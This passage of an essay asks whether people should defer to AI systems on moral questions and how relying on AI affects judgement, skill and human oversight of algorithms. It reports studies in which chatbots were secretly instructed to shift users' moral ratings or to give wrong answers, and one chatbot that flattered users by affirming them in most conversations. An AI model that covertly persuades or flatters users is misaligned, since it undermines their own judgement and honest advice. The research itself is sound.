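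An official who defers to a system that scored well against such a panel is indirectly deferring to the panel. This can still be rational, since someone in his first month has good reason to go along with what experienced colleagues would probably say. But the 69% from the example is then the chance that the panel would side with the machine against him, not the chance that the claimant lacked good cause. If he thinks the whole panel is wrong about neighbours, Meehl's actuary cannot settle the matter by counting past successes, because success was measured by agreement with the panel. The official can only give his reasons and see whether they persuade anyone. Some of those reasons will be moral, and many philosophers doubt that people should take moral conclusions on trust, even from a reliable source.

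## Deferring to AI systems on moral questions

A woman has to decide whether to move her father into a care home. He is 84, has early dementia and has fallen twice this winter, but he wants to stay in his own house. If she asks a well-tested AI system how likely he is to fall again, she can reasonably trust its answer, as she would trust a doctor's. It seems odder for her to ask whether moving him would be wrong, get the answer "no", and act on that alone.

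Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral verdict that comes without reasons *pure moral testimony*. It is puzzling why anyone should refuse such testimony if they could gain knowledge by accepting it. A lack of moral knowledge to gain wouldn't solve the puzzle, because people ought then to stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas those who refuse to defer want to make their own. Hills argues that people's preference for their own moral judgement can't be explained by the difficulty of identifying moral experts or by the experts' frequent disagreements, because these doubts apply equally to one's own judgement.

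### Moral understanding

Hills's own explanation is that people should aim for moral understanding, which is more than knowing the right answer. Suppose the daughter ought to leave her father at home for now, because he understands the risk of falling and accepts it. She understands this only if she can do six things reasonably well:

- follow someone else's explanation of why he should stay
- explain it in her own words
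- get from the reason to the conclusion
- draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case
- get from the conclusion back to the reason
- find the reason behind the right conclusion in a similar case.

The argument against deference then runs:

1. Moral understanding consists of these abilities.
2. People develop them through practice, and a bare verdict does not supply them.
3. An act has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and someone who acts on a bare verdict does not act for those reasons.
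4. A virtuous person has moral understanding and uses it to decide what to do.
5. So acting on a bare verdict falls short of a moral ideal, even when the verdict is correct.

The fourth ability on the list has the most practical value. In spring the father leaves the gas on overnight. His acceptance of the risk no longer settles whether he should stay at home, because the neighbours are also at risk and never accepted it. A daughter who understood the reasons for the first answer can see this, but one who was only told "leave him at home" has to ask again, and may not realise that she needs to.

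Premise 3 is more contentious. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it because honesty is good for business. Hills adds a shopkeeper who does it only because someone told him it was right. He means well, but she denies that his act has moral worth. The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees. A competent doctor's recommendation is a good reason to take a medicine, and she sees no reason why good moral advice should be different. Hills objects that Markovits then has trouble explaining what the expert has that the person who defers lacks. But Markovits could reply that the expert is more skilled without deserving more moral credit, which seems right about doctors.

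Robert Howell, another philosopher, imagines a service called "Google Morals" that answers moral questions correctly. He allows that its users could gain knowledge and act rightly, but thinks their characters would suffer. The daughter might learn that she ought to visit her father every day, yet have no wish to go and see no connection between this duty and anything else she believes. Hills points out that a person's own intuitions can be just as unmotivating and just as disconnected from their other beliefs. A correct answer could even be a first step, if the daughter starts visiting and comes to see why it matters.

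### Deferring to wiser friends

Most people know someone whose moral judgement is better than theirs, at least on some subjects. Karen Jones describes Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it in less obvious cases. Jones thinks that when the women he knows call a man sexist and Peter can't see why, he should take their word for it. Paulina Sliwa argues that moral deference often looks bad for reasons unrelated to deference itself. The stock examples involve people who don't know that killing the innocent is wrong, people who want to avoid responsibility, or questions so controversial that nobody could be a reliable guide. When a case has none of these features, she sees nothing wrong with trusting a friend's moral judgement.

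David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), puts more weight on the people who would suffer from a mistake. If a friend is more likely than the daughter to be right, she exposes her father to a greater risk of being wronged by insisting on her own judgement. He could fairly complain that she put his last years at risk to improve her moral understanding. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) makes the related point that deference can be less than ideal without being bad or giving anyone a reason to ignore reliable testimony.

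Hills concedes much of this. Her ideal describes a virtuous person, but some people who tried to imitate one would fail, and they would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Her argument therefore shows that something would be missing if the daughter deferred to a reliable adviser, more for the daughter than for her father, but not that she would act wrongly.

All these defences of deference assume that the adviser is more likely to be right. The daughter may have good evidence of this about a friend. She saw how the friend treated her own mother, and she remembers resisting advice that she later realised was right. She has no such history with a new chatbot, and its developers cannot provide an accuracy figure, because moral questions have no agreed answers. This lack of evidence better explains why deference about falls and deference about right and wrong should differ,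 at least for now. This reason would no longer hold if people found a way to establish that a system was morally reliable.

One objection would remain. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) reports Fileva's argument that people have a duty to their community to use their own moral judgement, because those who always defer rely on others to notice when the authorities are wrong. One daughter who defers to a wise friend does little harm in this way, but if millions of people deferred to the same system, there might be few left to notice its mistakes.

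### Kant on thinking for oneself

In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He blamed people for it when they lacked courage rather than intelligence, and mocked those who let a book understand things for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet. In *Conversational Heteronomy and Moral Autonomy in the Age of Large Language Models*, Gonzalez-Estrada argues that people who hand their judgement to chatbots return to this immaturity, which he calls "digital tutelage". He stresses that a language model only imitates reason and that its mechanism leaves no room for freedom.

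That last point adds little to Kant's complaint. He objected to people not thinking for themselves, whether they relied on a pastor, who is as free as anyone, or a book, which does not reason at all. His list also includes diet, so his demand that people think for themselves can't by itself explain why they may defer to others about facts but not about morals. Read strictly, it would forbid the daughter to trust a doctor's estimate of the risk of falling.

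Kant's demand is more plausible as a warning against deferring to avoid the effort of thinking. On that reading, someone who asks an AI system for arguments and tests them is using their own understanding. The daughter breaches the demand if she asks the system to avoid facing the question, and she would breach it equally by asking a pastor for the same reason. Kant was more lenient about people in official posts. He thought an army officer must obey orders on duty and a clergyman must teach his church's doctrine, provided both are free to criticise these in public. The essay therefore applies more to the daughter than to a welfare official who follows his office's reading of "good cause".

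### How far AI advice changes moral verdicts

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in various ways, and some answers argued for the sacrifice while others argued against it. They then gave each participant one of six such answers and asked for a verdict on a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

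They recruited 1,851 US residents and analysed the 767 who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The advice shifted verdicts in both versions and reversed the majority view about the bridge. Attributing it to a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT made almost no difference. Of the participants, 80% said that they would have reached the same verdict without advice. But the verdicts participants said they would have reached still depended on which advice they had been randomly assigned to read.

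Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two further studies of 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, though some decisions were resistant to both, particularly those based on negative emotions. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their verdict on the switch dilemma after reading a model's counterargument, and 37% did so on the bridge dilemma.

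Changing one's mind after reading an argument is not necessarily deference, because a person who weighs the argument and accepts it is doing what Hills recommends. Krügel and colleagues' more worrying result is that participants did not notice the influence. Someone who doesn't know that an argument has influenced her is unlikely to check it. The argument may also change without her knowledge, since *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on these two dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

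The influence can last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9, and then discuss them with chatbots. One chatbot had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, while another kept to neutral topics. For the 26 people with ratings in every condition, the averages were:

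| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter verdict | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient verdict | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| None | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

People rated the two chatbots as equally convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the persuasion. However, the persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people give them a second time, so the ratings may have shifted without any persuasion. The neutral condition is a weak check on this because its average was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a chatbot that pushed some people away from the middle would have been a better test.

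In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but the differences were not statistically significant. People still rated the chatbot as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers.

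The chatbot may have had so little effect because it agreed so readily. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70. A daughter who hints that she has already decided to move her father may therefore get mostly her own opinion back and be impressed by the adviser.

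### Why high ratings do not show moral expertise

People often rate moral reasoning by AI systems above that of human beings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 US adults read ten pairs of passages on why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbery at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and a student wrote the other. Readers, who did not know this, rated GPT-4's passages as more virtuous, intelligent, fair and trustworthy, but no more compassionate. They also agreed with GPT-4's passages more, by an average margin of about two pairs in ten. After readers were told that a computer had produced one passage in each pair, 80% of them identified it more than half the time.

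The students were philosophy beginners, although the researchers had picked the best answers from a class of 68. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the professional philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column in the New York Times. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

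Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas published after the release of the model they tested, GPT-4. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less. Their 187 pilot participants included MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Participants' ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but the group was so small that this result is compatible with no preference.

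In a second experiment with 642 people, those who had seen only the dilemmas preferred to get advice from AI in 27.4% of cases. Those who read both pieces of advice chose the AI's in 46.8% of cases when the sources were labelled and 53.7% when they were not. The first increase may be partly because the question changed from whose advice people would want to which advice was more useful. The second increase is clearer evidence that people rate advice lower when they know it came from a machine.

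These results show that people like the advice and find it useful. Showing that a system has moral expertise would also require evidence that people can recognise good moral advice. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a reader who gives a dilemma little thought may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long reflection. Raters also favour advice they agree with, so in a town where most people owned slaves, a columnist who condemned slavery would have scored badly for correctness. Fluent writing can also make a poor argument look better, which Meincke and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their study. Using expert raters helps with carelessness, but ethicists also disagree and can share the errors of their time.

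Researchers could base a better test on Hills's list of abilities. They could alter a morally relevant detail of a dilemma and see whether the system's verdict and reasons change accordingly, then reword the dilemma and see whether they stay the same. The ChatGPT of December 2022 failed the second part. Passing both parts would be better evidence of moral competence than a high rating, though it would not prove that the system's moral views were correct.

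### Three designs for a moral adviser

The simplest artificial moral adviser, which Landes and colleagues call an *authority machine*, gives verdicts. An early example, MedEthEx, learned from a medical ethicist's answers to sample cases and predicted what she would advise in new ones. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its verdicts only approximate one person's opinion. Other designs let users enter their own values. The daughter might rank her father's safety above his wishes, and the adviser would output "move him". But she would have settled the hardest question when she chose the ranking, perhaps before thinking about what he would lose.

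Suppose a woman overrides her father's wishes about where to live because an AI system recommended it. If the recommendation is correct, he benefits at once. But when her brother asks why she did it, she can only say that the system recommended it. The recommendation also combines a prediction about falls, on which she may reasonably defer, with a view about how much safety matters compared with living where he wants, and she can't tell how much it depends on each.

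A second design, which Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020, asks questions as Socrates did. It might ask what her father is afraid of, or what she meant when she promised her mother that he would never go into a home. She may realise that she meant she would not abandon him, and that she could keep that promise by visiting him in a nearby care home. She would have reached this conclusion herself and could explain it to her brother. But questions help less when she lacks a relevant idea. If she has never heard of a trial stay, she could answer many questions without thinking of one.

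A third design, the *inspiration machine*, is meant to inspire the user's own thinking. Landes and colleagues give the example of two coworkers who are considering a walk. One can tell the other that it is raining, or point to the window so that she sees for herself. An inspiration machine works like the second method. It may make claims as well as ask questions, as long as the user treats them as something to think about. It could tell the daughter that some people visit more happily once they no longer have to do the nursing, or that a confused person may find a move frightening even if he is safer afterwards. She would then consider whether either is true of her father. Landes and colleagues regard the Socratic adviser as the most promising kind of inspiration machine, but the care-home case suggests that it should also be allowed to raise considerations.

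Verdicts without reasons do not meet Hills's objection, but the other two designs can, because the daughter reaches a conclusion through reasons she grasps. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* supports this, arguing that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative instead of deferential. A verdict with reasons could also meet the objection if she examined the reasons and was prepared to reject them. The design makes this more or less likely but can't guarantee it, since a tired user may read "Are you sure he would be safe at home?" as an instruction to move him.

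Meeting the objection does not ensure a good decision either. An adviser that helps the daughter think, but agrees with her as readily as ChatGPT-5.5 did with the donors, might help her find respectable reasons for doing what suits her. If she is exhausted and resentful, her father might be better off if she followed a reliable verdict, but she has no good way of knowing whether a system's verdicts are reliable. She could ask the system for facts and for the best case against what she is inclined to do, and then talk to her father and to someone who knows them both.

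To check whether she has understood the answer or merely adopted it, she can also ask herself whether she would still move her father if he had fallen just as often but had no dementia. If she has no idea, she has probably deferred, even if the adviser only asked her questions.

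## What relying on AI systems does to the people who rely

Someone who asks a chatbot about one decision can still fall back on their own judgement. But if an official uses an AI system to work through forty files a day for ten years, the habit may affect how carefully he checks each file and, eventually, whether he could decide one without help. This matters because offices often defend delegation by pointing out that a person can always step in.

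### Reliance, over-reliance and loss of skill

*Reliance* means acting on a system's output or letting the system do part of the work, and it is often sensible. It becomes *over-reliance* when someone trusts the output more than the system's record on that sort of question justifies. An official who accepts the system's count of missed appointments is relying on it. If he also accepts its reading of "good cause" because its counts are accurate, he is over-relying on it, even if the reading is right.

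*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, leads to what psychologists call errors of commission and errors of omission. An official makes an error of commission if he signs a recommendation to stop payment even though page two mentions the neighbour. He makes an error of omission if he doesn't look for unusual excuses because the system is supposed to flag them and has flagged none.

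*Cognitive offloading* means giving a tool part of a mental task while staying in charge of the whole, as when someone uses a calculator. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast it with "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, treats it as their own, and may not realise that they have deferred. *Deskilling*, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, is slower. Automation bias can lead an official to a bad decision on his first day with the system, but it would take him months or years to forget how to judge an excuse.

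### Why people fail to catch the machine's mistakes

Suppose a welfare office tells its officials to check every recommendation, and the system is wrong about one file in fifty. An official who handles forty files a day will get, on average, less than one wrong recommendation a day. If a proper check takes fifteen minutes, checking them all would take him ten hours. He will start to skim, and on most days nothing will show him that he should have checked more carefully.

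People tend to miss things that rarely appear, even when they keep looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who check an AI system's output may therefore miss a larger share of its mistakes as the system becomes more accurate.

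Seeing the answer first can also change how the official reads the file. If he reads "Stop payment: no illness, no caring duties towards relatives" before opening the file, he will probably check whether those statements are true. They are, and the neighbour contradicts neither of them. If he had read the file first, he might have wondered where the claimant was on those three days.

Finally, people who reject a system's recommendation may have the extra work of explaining why. In his essay *The Death of Judgment?*, the legal scholar Thomas A. Smith draws attention to institutions that require reasons only from people who disagree, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). An official who follows a bad recommendation has done what everybody does, but one who overrules a good recommendation is solely responsible for the mistake.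 Even a conscientious official might therefore overrule the system only when he is almost certain it is wrong.

### Policies that require human oversight

Many governments count on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the software, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Ben Green argues that these policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do the overseeing, and that the evidence suggests they can't. One practical reason he gives, in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), is that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review. He thinks the policies also do harm, because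 the promise of a human check gives a false sense of security and makes it easier to adopt faulty algorithms.

Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review that justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. The welfare office would have to test its officials before buying the system, perhaps by planting wrong recommendations among real ones and counting how many the officials catch.

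The proposal seems sound, but the claim that "people can't oversee algorithms" is too general. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tend to improve on an AI system's results when they are better at the task than it is. So an official's skill at judging excuses probably affects how well he can oversee a system that judges them, and it would be worrying if using the system weakened that skill.

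### The experiments on cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave tested how readily people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. They used seven questions from a test in which each question is designed to have a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes a little thought. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

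Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. The three experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants in all.

The first experiment was conducted in a laboratory with 359 people. Those with access to an AI chat opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than people without access (77% versus 65%), and receiving more wrong answers did not significantly lower their confidence.

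The third experiment, with 450 people online, offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and told them after every question whether they had got it right. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

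Reward and feedback raised the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, but they also made people better at the puzzles generally. Compared with having no chatbot, wrong answers from one lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points among rewarded participants and about 12 among unrewarded ones, so the incentives did not obviously reduce the harm from bad advice.

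In the second experiment, time pressure lowered accuracy whether the chatbot was right or wrong. With 30 seconds for each question, regular users of the chatbot answered 71.3% correctly when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 80.0% and 20.4% when they had unlimited time. An official with forty files to get through is in a position closer to that of the timed participants.

The 79.8% figure probably overstates how much people surrendered. More than half of the answers were wrong even without AI, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, so some participants who followed it must have made errors they would have made alone. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People opened the chat on only 52.8% of the questions with wrong AI answers. If the chat made no difference when they left it closed, the overall loss of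 about 14 points implies a still large loss of about 27 points on the questions where they opened it.

The participants may not have behaved irrationally. Somebody who has found ChatGPT reliable on short puzzles has good reason to follow it, and nobody had warned the first group that it would be wrong half the time. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw says that surrender is not always bad and that the important thing is to know whether the AI is helping you think or thinking for you. He also describes the experiments as a clean demonstration of the phenomenon, not a complete map of how people use AI. Wharton Executive Education (2026) makes the bolder claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but results from seven puzzles cannot establish that.

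Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, those who scored higher on an intelligence test were less likely to do so, but there was no such relationship in the second. An office could not safely assume that intelligent officials would avoid this mistake.

### How often people hand over personal decisions

Experiments show what people do when a researcher gives them a chatbot. Finding out how often people hand over their own decisions requires looking at their conversations with chatbots, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* describes the evidence for actual delegation as uneven.

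Most chatbot use has little to do with personal decisions. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified about 1.9% of messages as concerning relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) that 2.9% of conversations were emotional or personal. Neither figure measures how often people delegate decisions, because someone may talk to a chatbot about her marriage only to put her thoughts in order.

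The study that comes closest is *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues carried out with Anthropic in 2026, using an automated classifier on about 1.5 million Claude conversations. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, to adopt a value judgement that is not really theirs, or to act against their own values, and called this potential for disempowerment. The severe form of each was rare:

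| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| The user's beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| The user's value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| The user's actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder forms were much more common, at roughly one conversation in 50 to 70 for each type. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships or lifestyle. At the rate in the last row alone, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have nearly 17,000 cases a day. In some cases, users asked for messages to a partner or relative and apparently sent them word for word. Some came back to say that they regretted it and should have trusted their own instincts.

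Users rated conversations with the potential for disempowerment more highly than others. But ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that someone had acted on a distorted value judgement or plan. People seem to like the advice at the time and think worse of it after living with the result, which should make developers cautious about training on immediate ratings. Sharma and colleagues also found that the potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although they could not say why. The people using Claude, the models, or both may have changed.

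These figures measure risk more than harm, since a classifier cannot detect whether the user called her sister before sending the message. It also misses people who ask once and follow the answer without comment, as participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments usually did when they opened the chat.

### Vallor on losing moral skill

Someone who hands over a few decisions may regret them, but someone who hands over most of them may also become worse at deciding. The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes this argument about moral decisions in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She starts from Aristotle's view that practical wisdom comes from experience and argues roughly as follows:

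1. Acting well takes moral skill, such as noticing what matters in a situation and responding to it in the right way. Good intentions are not enough.
2. People acquire this skill by repeated practice in the right settings, and they need to go on practising.
3. Technology can take those occasions away, much as factory machinery took over the work in which craftsmen had learned their trade.
4. People may then lose moral skill, or never acquire it.

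Vallor discusses weapons that choose their own targets, digital media that fragment attention, and robots that look after the old and the sick. A son who cares for his mother learns when to insist that she eats and when to leave her alone. If a robot cares for her from the start, he may never learn this. Vallor doesn't think this loss of moral skill is inevitable, since technology can be designed to give people more practice. She argues that the outcome matters because moral skill is part of living well, not just a means of getting things done.

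People also develop moral skill outside work. An official who no longer weighs excuses at work still has to decide whether to believe his teenage son and whether to forgive a friend who let him down. Software for benefits files probably wouldn't make him worse at either. But he might well lose something narrower, such as a sense of what a week is like for someone on benefits who is nursing a neighbour. He could only have got that from hundreds of files and interviews, and it is the part of moral skill that his job requires. A recruit who has used the system from his first day may be worse off, because he will never have had it.

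Nobody has measured whether relying on AI systems weakens people's moral skill. This would be hard to measure, since researchers would need an agreed way to score moral judgement before and after people relied on the systems. Medicine offers better evidence about deskilling in general, because doctors' judgements can often be checked.

### The colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients prevent more cancers. In late 2021 four centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It ran only on some days, so Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, could look at how well doctors did without it.

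Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and detection fell in all four centres.

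However, the study cannot show that AI caused the decline. Researchers randomly assigned the days with and without AI, but this fairly tests only the software's effect on the day it is used. To test the effect of getting used to it, they would have had to randomly choose which centres got the software and compare them with centres that did not. Without that comparison, something else that changed that winter could be responsible.

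In January 2022 Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 of the relevant colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. Venet Osmani, who works on clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the heavier workload alone might have led tired or hurried doctors to miss more. The patients coming off the waiting lists may also have differed in ways that the records did not capture.

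Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was more than the 22.4% they found without it in the same months but less than the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of such software may exaggerate its benefits because the doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at finding adenomas. That is possible, but heavier workloads or different patients would also lower both later figures.

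Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which could happen within weeks to people who can still recognise an adenoma. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on the software to spot growths may pay more attention to other things, such as whether they have seen the whole bowel. In reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive answer.

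### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only that one study. Several other studies suggest the opposite.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they used detection software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

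| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The study could have missed a loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors, because some did very few colonoscopies in the last period (one did only 14) and they had gained well over a year of experience by then. The evidence on the experienced doctors is firmer, but it doesn't rule out a modest decline either.

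The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right, because Budzyń and colleagues observed doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues observed doctors after it had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the software is removed. Even so, someone would have to notice the problem before the software was removed.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one hospital for three years. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at it improved, while weaker ones did not change. The research team included developers of the software, and the doctors may have improved over three years for unrelated reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach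 and colleagues, 2025) looked back at only six doctors and concluded that learning with computer-aided detection had improved trainees' later work.

Randomised experiments on learning give clearer evidence about causes. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils, giving some of them access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn a new programming tool. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without it. Participants who used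 the AI to understand the code tended to do better than those who let it write everything.

Professional Go players are the most encouraging case. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that players' decisions improved markedly after AI systems had overtaken them. Players study with these systems but have to play their matches alone, so they have a reason to work out why a move is good, and their next match tests whether they have understood it. An official who uses the system for every file lacks both that reason and that test.

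On this evidence, people who work through a problem before consulting an AI system may well get better, while those who take its answer instead tend to learn less. It is much less certain whether experienced people also lose skills they already have.

### How sound decisions could undermine oversight

Thomas A. Smith is interested in the case where the machine gives reliably better advice than the official's own judgement. His argument, as Legal Theory Blog outlines it, can be set out like this:

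1. On each file, the machine is more likely to be right than the official.
2. So on each file, he has good reason to follow it.
3. He keeps his judgement by using it, and following the machine gives him no practice.
4. The office asks for reasons only when he departs from a recommendation, so he has little occasion to practise otherwise.
5. Over a career, he may therefore lose the ability to tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one.
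6. People need that ability if they are to have meaningful control over the machine.
7. So they may lose control of it through a series of decisions each of which was sensible.

Smith contrasts this with the lack of courage Kant complained of, since one can at least urge people to be braver. The official here has not been cowardly or lazy on any particular day, so telling him to think for himself won't help. Smith sees this as a problem of institutional design.

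In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a factory leaves its operators to watch for rare failures and take over when one occurs. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation did, but the operators now get less practice.

The second step follows if the official considers only the file in front of him, as the earlier arithmetic of deference showed. It is less obvious if he also counts the effect of deferring on his future judgement. But that effect is tiny for any one file, and the claimant could fairly object to bearing a greater risk of losing her income so that he can stay in practice, so the conflict is hard to resolve case by case.

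The evidence is weakest for the third step. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results, and none lasted close to the length of a career. How the official follows the machine also matters. If he decides each file himself before looking at the recommendation, he practises on every one and can still defer. This takes time, and managers in a busy office will be tempted to let him skip it.

The sixth step needs qualification, because some kinds of control do not require skill in judging individual cases. If an update made the system refuse three times as many claimants, anyone who read the monthly figures would notice. But if the system had always refused claimants who cared for a neighbour, the figures would look steady, and only someone who could judge such a case would see anything wrong.

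### The comparison with mental arithmetic

One objection is that people have lost skills to machines before and hardly missed them. Few adults can now do long division in their heads, for example. People may likewise hardly miss the skill of judging excuses. Van de Sande and colleagues write that skill reallocation, if properly managed, can help build trust in AI, much as happened with calculators and autopilots.

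Losing skill at mental arithmetic did little harm, but the reasons do not all apply to judgement. A calculator that gives the right answer today will give it tomorrow, whereas a supplier may replace the model behind the office's system without anyone there noticing. Anyone who doubts a calculator can check the sum on another one or on paper. An official who doubts the system's reading of "good cause" could ask a second model, but it may have learned from much the same texts and share the mistake.

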